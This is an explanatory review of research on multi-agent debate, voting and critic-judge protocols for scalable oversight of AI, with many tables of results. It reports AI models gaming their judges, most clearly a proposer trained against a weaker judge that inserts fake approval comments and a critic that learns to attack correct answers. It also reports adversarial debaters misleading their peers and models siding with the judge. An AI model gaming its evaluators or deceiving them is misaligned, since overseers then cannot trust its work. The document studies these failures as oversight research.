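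*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Yilun Du and colleagues, popularized the method. On arithmetic problems, a single AI was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of separate answers 69.0%, and a discussion 81.8%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", which later proved important.

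### Discussion against a vote of the same size

Three AIs that answer in three rounds produce nine answers, so a fair comparison is a vote over nine answers written separately. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 small models:

| Average accuracy | One answer | Discussion | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
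| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| All four | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Discussion and voting both did better than a single answer. They differed significantly only on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Discussion also required the AIs to process 3.4 times as much text, because each AI rereads the others' answers in every round.

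Some reported failures of discussion may have a mundane technical cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and long discussions sometimes left the AIs no room to answer. In one comparison, discussion trailed voting by 1.8 percentage points, but the two were level once Ferreira and colleagues gave the models room for more text.

Other tests also favour voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote over the first answers of five copies of a model with several forms of discussion among the copies. For one model, the vote was right 76.9% of the time and the best form of discussion 73.8%. For another, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting also took less computation here because it needed no discussion.

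In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried five discussion methods with four models on nine tests. Each method did significantly better than a single model told to think step by step in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods usually beat a model that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the early enthusiasm for discussion may have come from comparing it with this weaker baseline.

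Voting isn't always more accurate than discussion. In *MADIAVE* (2025), AIs worked out the attributes of products from pictures and text. With ten model calls for each method, discussion was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%, a small lead on one task.

### Why talking may add nothing

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an AI's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The AI gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. Each time it sees a member of the group give an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

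Suppose five AIs each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five first answers will be right and two wrong. Each AI then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. Its weights become 9 and 6 on average, which is still 60%. A single discussion may raise the AIs' confidence in the right answer to 11 out of 15 or lower it to 6 out of 15, but the average across discussions stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

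A majority vote among five separate answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 60% for a single answer, because the voters' mistakes partly cancel out. If the AIs discuss for one round before voting, the figure falls to 67.5%, because they have influenced each other and are more likely to make the same mistake.

This model's weakness is that its AIs count answers and ignore reasons. Claidière and colleagues found that, among people, arguments spread the right answer much better than answers alone. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which AIs use each other's responses to work out the idea behind a question, and discussion can beat voting under certain conditions. The two theories differ on whether a good argument persuades an AI more than a bad one.

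### Giving up right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* suggests that AIs are often bad at telling the difference. Its groups had three members, drawn from a fairly strong model (GPT-4o-mini), a weaker one (Llama 3.1 8B) and a much weaker one (Mistral 7B). The table compares a vote before the discussion with a vote after it, for five of the ten groups:

| Group | Common-sense questions | Academic questions | School maths |
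|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |

Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases, each pairing one of ten groups with one of three subjects. Most AIs that started with a wrong answer kept it, and more AIs switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An AI was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other AI in its group shared it.

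A weak model hurt models of middling ability the most. Two Llamas discussing with Mistral lost about twice as much accuracy as three Llamas discussing among themselves, while two GPTs discussing with Mistral lost only a little. A strong model could also help, as GPT did when it joined two Llamas on academic questions and maths.

The researchers then told the AIs to maximise a payoff they would receive for each right answer. The AIs abandoned at least as many right answers as before, and in many cases more. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the experiment can't show what training on a real reward would do.

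Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite in their transcripts, where helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one. They included much newer models, which may be harder to mislead. But these discussions still did no better than a vote, so correcting more mistakes than it introduces isn't enough to make discussion worth the extra computation.

### Consensus against an adversarial format

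Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared discussion with a format in which one AI argues for an answer and another has to challenge it. These are the average scores on seven sets of text questions:

| Model | One AI | Vote over five answers | Discussion | Adversarial format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
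| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Discussion beat the adversarial format with every model, by 3 to 16 percentage points. Cooperation may not explain the whole gap, because the formats differ in other ways too. The discussion had three AIs and ended in a majority vote. The adversarial format had only two AIs, with assigned roles, so it couldn't benefit from a vote in the same way. Discussion beat voting alone by at most 1.3 points, which suggests that much of its advantage over the adversarial format comes from combining several answers.

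On questions with images, discussion scored 2 to 5 points higher than voting. But the voting used answers reached by step-by-step reasoning, which made all five models in that test less accurate on images than answering directly. A vote over direct answers might have closed the gap.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65, the AIs had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, one AI had given the right answer but the final step didn't select it. So these discussions failed more often because the AIs shared mistaken assumptions than because an AI gave up a right answer under pressure.

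### Panels that judge a debate

An oversight team could also ask several judges to confer after they read a debate. Carro and colleagues tried this with their debates about supersonic aircraft and other technologies. Each judge read a debate and gave a verdict, and then the panel either voted or discussed the debate.

Most of the AI panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that the researchers had prompted to hold a right or wrong general belief about the technology. Some three-member panels had two well-informed judges and others had only one, so overall accuracy started near 50% by design.

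When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The drop came from panels with a well-informed majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% as they gave up right answers that a simple vote would have kept. Assuming the two kinds of panel were equally common, panels with a misinformed majority improved only from about 5% to 6%. Judges who could discuss without having to agree ended at 50.0% accuracy, about the same as before the debate.

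Judges in the minority gave way far more often than those in the majority. They changed their verdicts 25% of the time when they were free to disagree, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Being right didn't protect them, at least among copies:

| Panel, free to disagree | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
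|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of copies, well-informed minority judges were also slightly more confident than misinformed ones, yet they gave in to the majority more often. The difference in how often they gave in may be due to chance, since it was not significant once Carro and colleagues controlled for confidence (p = 0.22).

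Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of panel was highly significant for seven judges but not for three.

It isn't clear that using different models caused this improvement, because Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic personas. Some of the other models may also have followed their assigned beliefs less consistently than Claude did, and reverted during the discussion to the answers they would have given without those beliefs. Nobody tested a vote among the mixed judges, so we can't tell whether the discussion was necessary.

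Groups of two to four people showed no benefit from discussing the debate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Voting looked better, though much of the gain came from the debate itself, since single judges also improved after reading one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts by majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion may have added nothing because, unlike in the logic puzzles, nobody could prove the answer to the others.

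### Telling an AI to dissent, or using one that disagrees

One remedy for premature agreement is to add an AI meant to disrupt it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built such a "catfish agent" for groups of AIs that diagnose medical cases. They had found that two existing systems settled on a diagnosis without real discussion in at least 61% of the hard questions examined.

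The catfish agent watches the discussion for overlooked diagnoses and weak reasoning. It asks gentle questions if the group is drifting towards an answer, and objects strongly if everyone agrees at once. For the hardest cases, it can choose its own specialty, such as kidney medicine, and the other AIs have to answer its challenge.

On a set of hard medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 36% without the catfish agent to 50% with it. A version of the agent that didn't adjust its tone reached 45%, so tone seems to have mattered. A vote over separate step-by-step answers by the same model scored 37% on these questions, though Wang and colleagues did not match the compute used by the two methods. With the catfish agent, the share of medium-difficulty cases that ended in silent agreement fell from 62% to 17%.

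These conditions favoured dissent. The benchmark's designers chose the hard questions partly because models did badly on them, so the group's first answer was usually wrong and an objection rarely risked overturning a correct one. Constant objections would do more harm in a group that was usually right.

Using different models is closer to inviting a genuine dissenter, because the models disagree without being told to. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies. But when the researchers gave copies of a model contrasting personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Nearly identical personalities did even more harm, so the harm seems to come from playing a part at all.

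But real disagreement didn't make discussion better than voting. The mixed teams of three scored 88.4% after discussion, while a vote over the same number of separate answers from the same models scored 89.4%. Zhang and colleagues tested five discussion methods and found that mixing models improved all of them. Li and colleagues found that mixed groups usually scored between the worst and best groups made up of copies of one model. A designer who knows which model is best may therefore gain little accuracy by mixing it with others, though a mixture is safer when nobody knows which is best.

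A mixed group's accuracy also depends on whether its members are honest. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three AIs hard maths problems. When the group consisted of copies of one model, its honest members finished with 42% accuracy. Replacing one copy with an honest AI from another model family raised this to 71%, but replacing it with one that tried to mislead the others lowered it to 22%.

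Mixing models also offered some protection. In a group of copies with one hostile member, replacing an honest copy with an honest but different model made the group less likely to abandon a right answer. Among problems that all the honest members had started out getting right, the share the group ended up getting wrong fell from 31% to 6%. The new model may simply have been better at maths than the copy it replaced. Hostile members are still a serious problem for oversight, because the AI under supervision may have a reason to mislead. A hostile member can change the other members' votes in a discussion, whereas it controls only its own in a vote over separate answers.

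### Pooling evidence and pressure to agree

In these experiments, "cooperation" can mean that AIs pool evidence, which gives each of them new information, or that they pressure each other to agree, which changes answers without adding information. Both processes end in consensus, and an overseer who sees only the final answer can't tell which one produced it.

The panels of Claude copies come closest to isolating the effect of pressure to agree. The copies exchanged arguments in both conditions, but accuracy fell significantly only when they had to agree. The comparison isn't perfect, because Carro and colleagues scored group decisions in one condition and individual judges in the other.

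In most of the tests where voting did as well as discussion, every AI saw the same question and the same facts, so the AIs had little evidence to pool. A vote would fail on a hidden profile, a task in which the facts are split among the members and each member's share points to the wrong answer.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts hidden profiles to groups of AIs. A single AI can solve each task when it has all the facts, so a group's failure must come from how its members share and combine information.

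*Consilience* (2026) summarises results from HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado gave to groups of AIs built from 15 models. The groups often had all the facts they needed between them but still agreed on a wrong answer, much as groups of people do. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling what they knew.

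## Does criticism work better when the critic chooses its own side?

An AI critic that may either support an answer or object to it is the closest AI counterpart to a genuine dissenter. Nemeth's participants thought more openly when a dissenter seemed to believe the objection. Giving the critic a choice also has a more practical benefit for a judge, because the decision to object is then some evidence of a mistake even before the judge reads the argument, whereas a critic that was told to object can help only through its argument.

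### What an objection is worth

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and the judge can't tell which. The judge can either reject every answer the critic objects to, or ignore the critic and accept them all.

| Critic | Objects to wrong answers (of 30) | Objects to right answers (of 70) | Correct verdicts if the judge follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
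| Discerning, free to choose | 24 | 7 | 87 |
| Deferential, free to choose | 12 | 2 | 80 |
| Told always to object | 30 | 70 | 30 |

A judge that accepts every answer gets 70 verdicts right, so the constant objector is useless to it. The discerning critic helps because 24 of its 31 objections are justified and 63 of the 69 answers it supports are right.

A better judge could still learn from a critic that always objects. Suppose the judge read all 100 objections, accepted 20 of the 30 that pointed to real mistakes, and wrongly accepted 7 of the 70 false alarms. It would reach 83 correct verdicts. The critic's freedom to choose its side therefore matters most when the judge is bad at telling good objections from bad ones.

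The best critic also depends on how often the answers are right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the critics made mistakes at the same rates, following the discerning critic would give 89 correct verdicts, one fewer than accepting every answer. Following the deferential critic would give about 91.

### A critic that may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a protocol with a critic of this kind:

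1. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a question.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the answer, decides whether to agree or disagree, and gives its reasons.
3. The two write two more rounds of argument. They write at the same time, and neither may change sides.
4. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right.

The judge could read the whole problem and the whole answer, unlike the judges in the experiments with hidden stories. In the programming tasks, the prompt described the exercise as a collaborative code review. Under its rules, the critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct, and both AIs could lose if the critic missed a bug. These rules were only instructions, and nobody trained the models on such rewards.

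The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested the judge with the answer alone, and with the answer plus the critic's first statement.

The experiments used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Software could check every answer. The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, depending on the model and the task. Alone, the judges solved between 52% and 65% of the programming problems, but only 13% to 29% of the puzzles.

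### Large gains for some pairs of models

In three of the five pairings, the judge's macro-F1, which averages its scores on right and wrong answers, was 14.0 to 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points. These could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a gain of about three points.

In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added more than 700 mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. These are the macro-F1 scores, out of 100:

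| Task | Proposer and critic → judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and first criticism | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
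| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The maths results look weaker when we compare debate with showing the judge only the answer. Consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution to the judge, made all three maths judges worse by 7 to 11 points because it led them to accept more wrong answers. Debate between the gpt-oss models did better than consultancy but no better than the answer alone. By this stricter comparison, criticism clearly helped in only four of the eight pairings.

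The extra text doesn't explain the gains in programming. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen pair did not improve significantly and the smaller pair got worse.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three successful pairings from May, debate mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The figures below are shares of all answers, right and wrong:

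| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |

These critics reduced the more harmful kind of mistake without increasing the other, unlike a devil's advocate who objects to everything. This is probably because they seldom objected to right answers. The Gemini and Opus critics did so in less than 2% of all cases, and the larger Qwen critic in 3.5%.

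The Opus results also show how a critic can help by agreeing. When Opus 4.5 judged from the answer alone, it rejected a right answer in 21.0% of all cases. When it also saw the critic's first statement, this fell to 0.8%. It accepted a wrong answer slightly more often, in 19.2% of all cases instead of 16.0%, but its total error rate fell from 37% to 20%. A critic that had to object every time could not have helped the judge in this way.

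The later rounds of argument rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the three successful pairings, the verdict after the full debate matched the one after the critic's first statement in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after the first criticism cut the estimated cost per problem from about six cents to two. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

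### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues write that criticism helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

Every model used as a critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough. The gap between the critic's and the judge's ability to classify answers predicted the results better. In the two unsuccessful programming pairings, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge did without help, so it had little to offer.

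They tested this further by replacing the Qwen judge with the larger model already acting as proposer and critic. The larger model scored 80.1 with the answer alone, compared with 66.1 for the original judge, but the two judges scored almost the same after debate. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The judge's instructions also mattered. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With that prompt, the smaller Qwen judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. A simpler prompt improved its performance with consultancy, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate for that pair. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was only 1.9 points and no longer significant.

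The shrinking lead is not necessarily a problem for scalable oversight, where the judge is supposed to be weaker than the critic, but it does mean that the size of the benefit depends on the models and prompts. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before using them on other questions.

### A judge who checks the criticism

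One programming task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem and approved the program. When the critic drew attention to the lower limit, the judge worked out for itself that three points need a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept a total of 3, and rejected the program.

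The gpt-oss judge failed a similar test. When the input was 0, the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on 0 but misstated what it would print. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. Among correct verdicts, the successful judges had checked the answer themselves at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% and 53%. These two judges checked less when a critic was added, apparently because they treated the criticism as testimony to summarise.

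No person verified these labels, though. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

### When the critic is wrong

A judge that really checked the criticism should often notice when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues reported the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, for three pairings:

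| Proposer and critic → judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

We should expect some of this drop, because the critic makes more mistakes on hard questions, which are also hard for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the judge in the larger Qwen pair checked nearly everything. The judge may work through an example and still reach whatever conclusion the critic suggested.

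The error rates in the May paper support this suspicion. A judge that copied the critic's opinion would have been wrong on 10.7% of the larger Qwen model's programs, while the actual judge was wrong on 12.1% after debate. Copying would have been only slightly less accurate than judging in the Gemini pair (9.1% wrong against 8.3%) and the Opus pair (21.9% against 19.3%). The gpt-oss judge rarely checked, yet it was wrong on 16.9%, against 20.3% if it had copied its critic. Debate did not help it because it was already as accurate without the critic. The critic's advantage over the judge therefore seems to explain more of the results than how diligently the judge checked.

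A judge can reasonably follow a critic that is honest and usually right. But the critic in these experiments was a copy of the AI being supervised. If that AI were trying to get a bad program approved, a judge that followed the critic would offer no protection.

Even an honest critic can mislead the judge by making a mistake. In another programming problem, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. Invented objections were more common in programming than in the logic puzzles, probably because a false trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program.

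The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, which may have made the critic's errors harder for the judge to recognise.

### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with university debaters, raised two objections in a comment on the post by Elasky and colleagues. One was that their F1 measure might favour debate, because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer and F1 penalises a judge that gives the same verdict most of the time.

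Two judges that guess at random can get different macro-F1 scores. If half of the answers are right, a judge that guesses "right" half the time gets 50, while one that guesses "right" 90% of the time gets about 40.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the measure and worked out how much of their result it could explain. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that accepted answers at random at those rates would score 49.8 and 48.7, a difference of about one point, while the real difference was 14 points.

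They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50%, however often it says "right". Debate significantly improved balanced accuracy over consultancy in the same five pairings, by 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points, but not in the other three. Ordinary accuracy also rose in those five pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. This answers the objection about the measure, though these figures still compare debate with consultancy and not with the answer alone.

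Michael also objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help, rather than adversarial debate. Michael thinks research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models with both kinds of reward.

In the proposed cooperative version, the AIs would win or lose reward when they disagreed. They would get nothing for agreeing, or a penalty if they agreed on a wrong answer. So a critic that expected to persuade the judge would still have a reason to object to a right answer.

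Michael's description seems fair. The experiment shows that a judge can benefit from a second opinion from a stronger model that has no incentive to mislead it. The result is useful for checking answers today, but it doesn't show that the protocol would work with a critic that gained from deceiving the judge.

### Freedom to choose did not always help

In an earlier experiment, in February 2026, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, also let the AIs choose their positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. The judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, were weaker than most of those in the later study.

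In one programming condition, two AIs each wrote a program and defended it. The judge approved 30% of the wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% after separate consultancies, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and assumed that at least one was right. Each AI had its own program to defend, so neither had the sole job of deciding whether another's answer was correct.

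Elasky and colleagues later blamed much of this on faulty tests in the programming benchmark. One task asked for a list of dates that included both ends of a range. For 1 to 10 January, the correct list has ten dates, but the test accepted only nine, so a judge that approved a correct program got no credit for it. Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, though. When two AIs each defended their own answer, debate was significantly worse than consultancy in six of eight comparisons, and only four of the eight involved programming. At least two of the failures must have been on logic puzzles, where answers are checked directly against the grid.

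### No direct comparison with an assigned critic

None of these experiments changes only whether the critic may choose its side or must object. In the open debates of 2024, where the opponent had to disagree, debate had no clear advantage over open consultancy. Debate did better in the 2026 experiments, where the critic could agree, but the models, tasks and measures also differed.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their AIs had to keep their first answers in one condition and could change them in the other, but the instructions also differed. Kenton and colleagues compared their "Honest Broker" critic with one they told never to confirm a solution, but both behaved the same way after training on the judge's verdicts.

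Researchers could test this directly by giving the same answers to two copies of a critic, letting one choose its side and telling the other to object, then showing each set of criticisms to the same judge. They could also vary whether the judge knows that the critic had a choice. This would show how much of any benefit comes from better arguments and how much comes from the judge knowing that the critic could have agreed.

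Even a free choice may not reveal what an AI believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then gave them a judge with the opposite view. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, although their arguments against those opinions were rated higher for quality. But when they could choose a side, they tended to prefer the judge's. If a critic does the same with factual answers, it will agree whenever the judge seems inclined to accept an answer, which is when the judge most needs an objection.

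## Does an instruction to cooperate survive training to persuade a judge?

Earlier experiments prompted AIs to argue cooperatively but didn't train them on the judge's verdicts. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a critic on a judge's verdicts, and it learned to attack right answers as well as wrong ones, even when its prompt told it to be honest. The training still made the AI that wrote the answers more accurate, and the improvement lasted.

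### How an AI learns from a judge

Reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts repeats three steps many times:

1. The AI writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. Training adjusts the AI so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

Suppose the judge approves 90% of working programs and 30% of faulty ones, so an AI earns more reward by fixing its bugs. But if the judge approves 95% of faulty programs that include a comment claiming that a senior engineer has tested the code, adding the comment earns more than fixing the bugs. It is also easier to learn, because the same comment works for every program, while each bug needs its own fix.

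This is reward hacking, and it can undo earlier progress. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI that learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The AI's reasoning also became formulaic and increasingly unrelated to the task. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

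### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker AI was judging a stronger one for most of the experiment.

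In the baseline, the model tried to solve a problem, and the judge voted on whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that commented on the solution before the vote. The proposer, which wrote the solution, received the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so the reward was constant-sum.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. The proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic who had already approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

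In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type any letters that remain. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. It also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in this version. The judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

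With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*A* × *D* − *B* × *C*) / √((*A* + *B*)(*A* + *C*)(*D* + *B*)(*D* + *C*))

*A* and *B* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *C* and *D* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for a score of 0.69. If the proposer learns a trick that makes the judge accept 24 of the 30 wrong answers, the score falls to 0.14, even though the judge treats right answers as before.

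The proposer's accuracy also peaked at a higher level with a critic. These are the best results on problems that the model had not trained on:

| What the proposer learned from | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers gives a rough upper limit. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that limit:

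(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain of two percentage points is modest. It probably matters more that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and would probably train the baseline past that point.

Some of the difference may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. But accuracy with the critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held steady, which suggests that the proposer had finished improving and still did not start to hack the judge.

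### An honest broker that earns reward by winning

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt told the critic that its primary duty was to the truth, and that misleading the judge would be a failure in its role. The other prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it couldn't find a mistake, it was to point out the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was right.

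The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and it behaved the same way with either prompt. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which was often useful. It also learned to criticize the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones.

Complaints gradually replace confirmations because of how the critic is rewarded. The critic receives 0 if it confirms a correct solution and all eight of the judge's votes go to the proposer, but 0.125 if it complains about the wording and changes one vote.

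The evidence for this convergence is a qualitative, partly automated reading of the transcripts, and only one of the four main debate runs used the attacking prompt. The two critics might still have differed in how often they made unfair objections.

Kenton and colleagues do not think a lying critic means that the protocol has failed. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Nobody runs the critic after training, so they mainly care whether the proposer has learned to give answers that survive attack.

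At its best, the critic worked as intended. In one late example, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. Its answer relied on an intermediate value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge rejected the answer.

The same training could make the critic a worse adviser to an engineer who wants a second opinion on a single program. If the critic rarely confirms good answers, its objection is only weak evidence that the program is wrong.

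### Instructions to mislead

Training also overrode most instructions to be dishonest. In other experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it obeyed, though sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training it ignored the prompt and solved the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem won the judge's votes more easily than defending a mistake.

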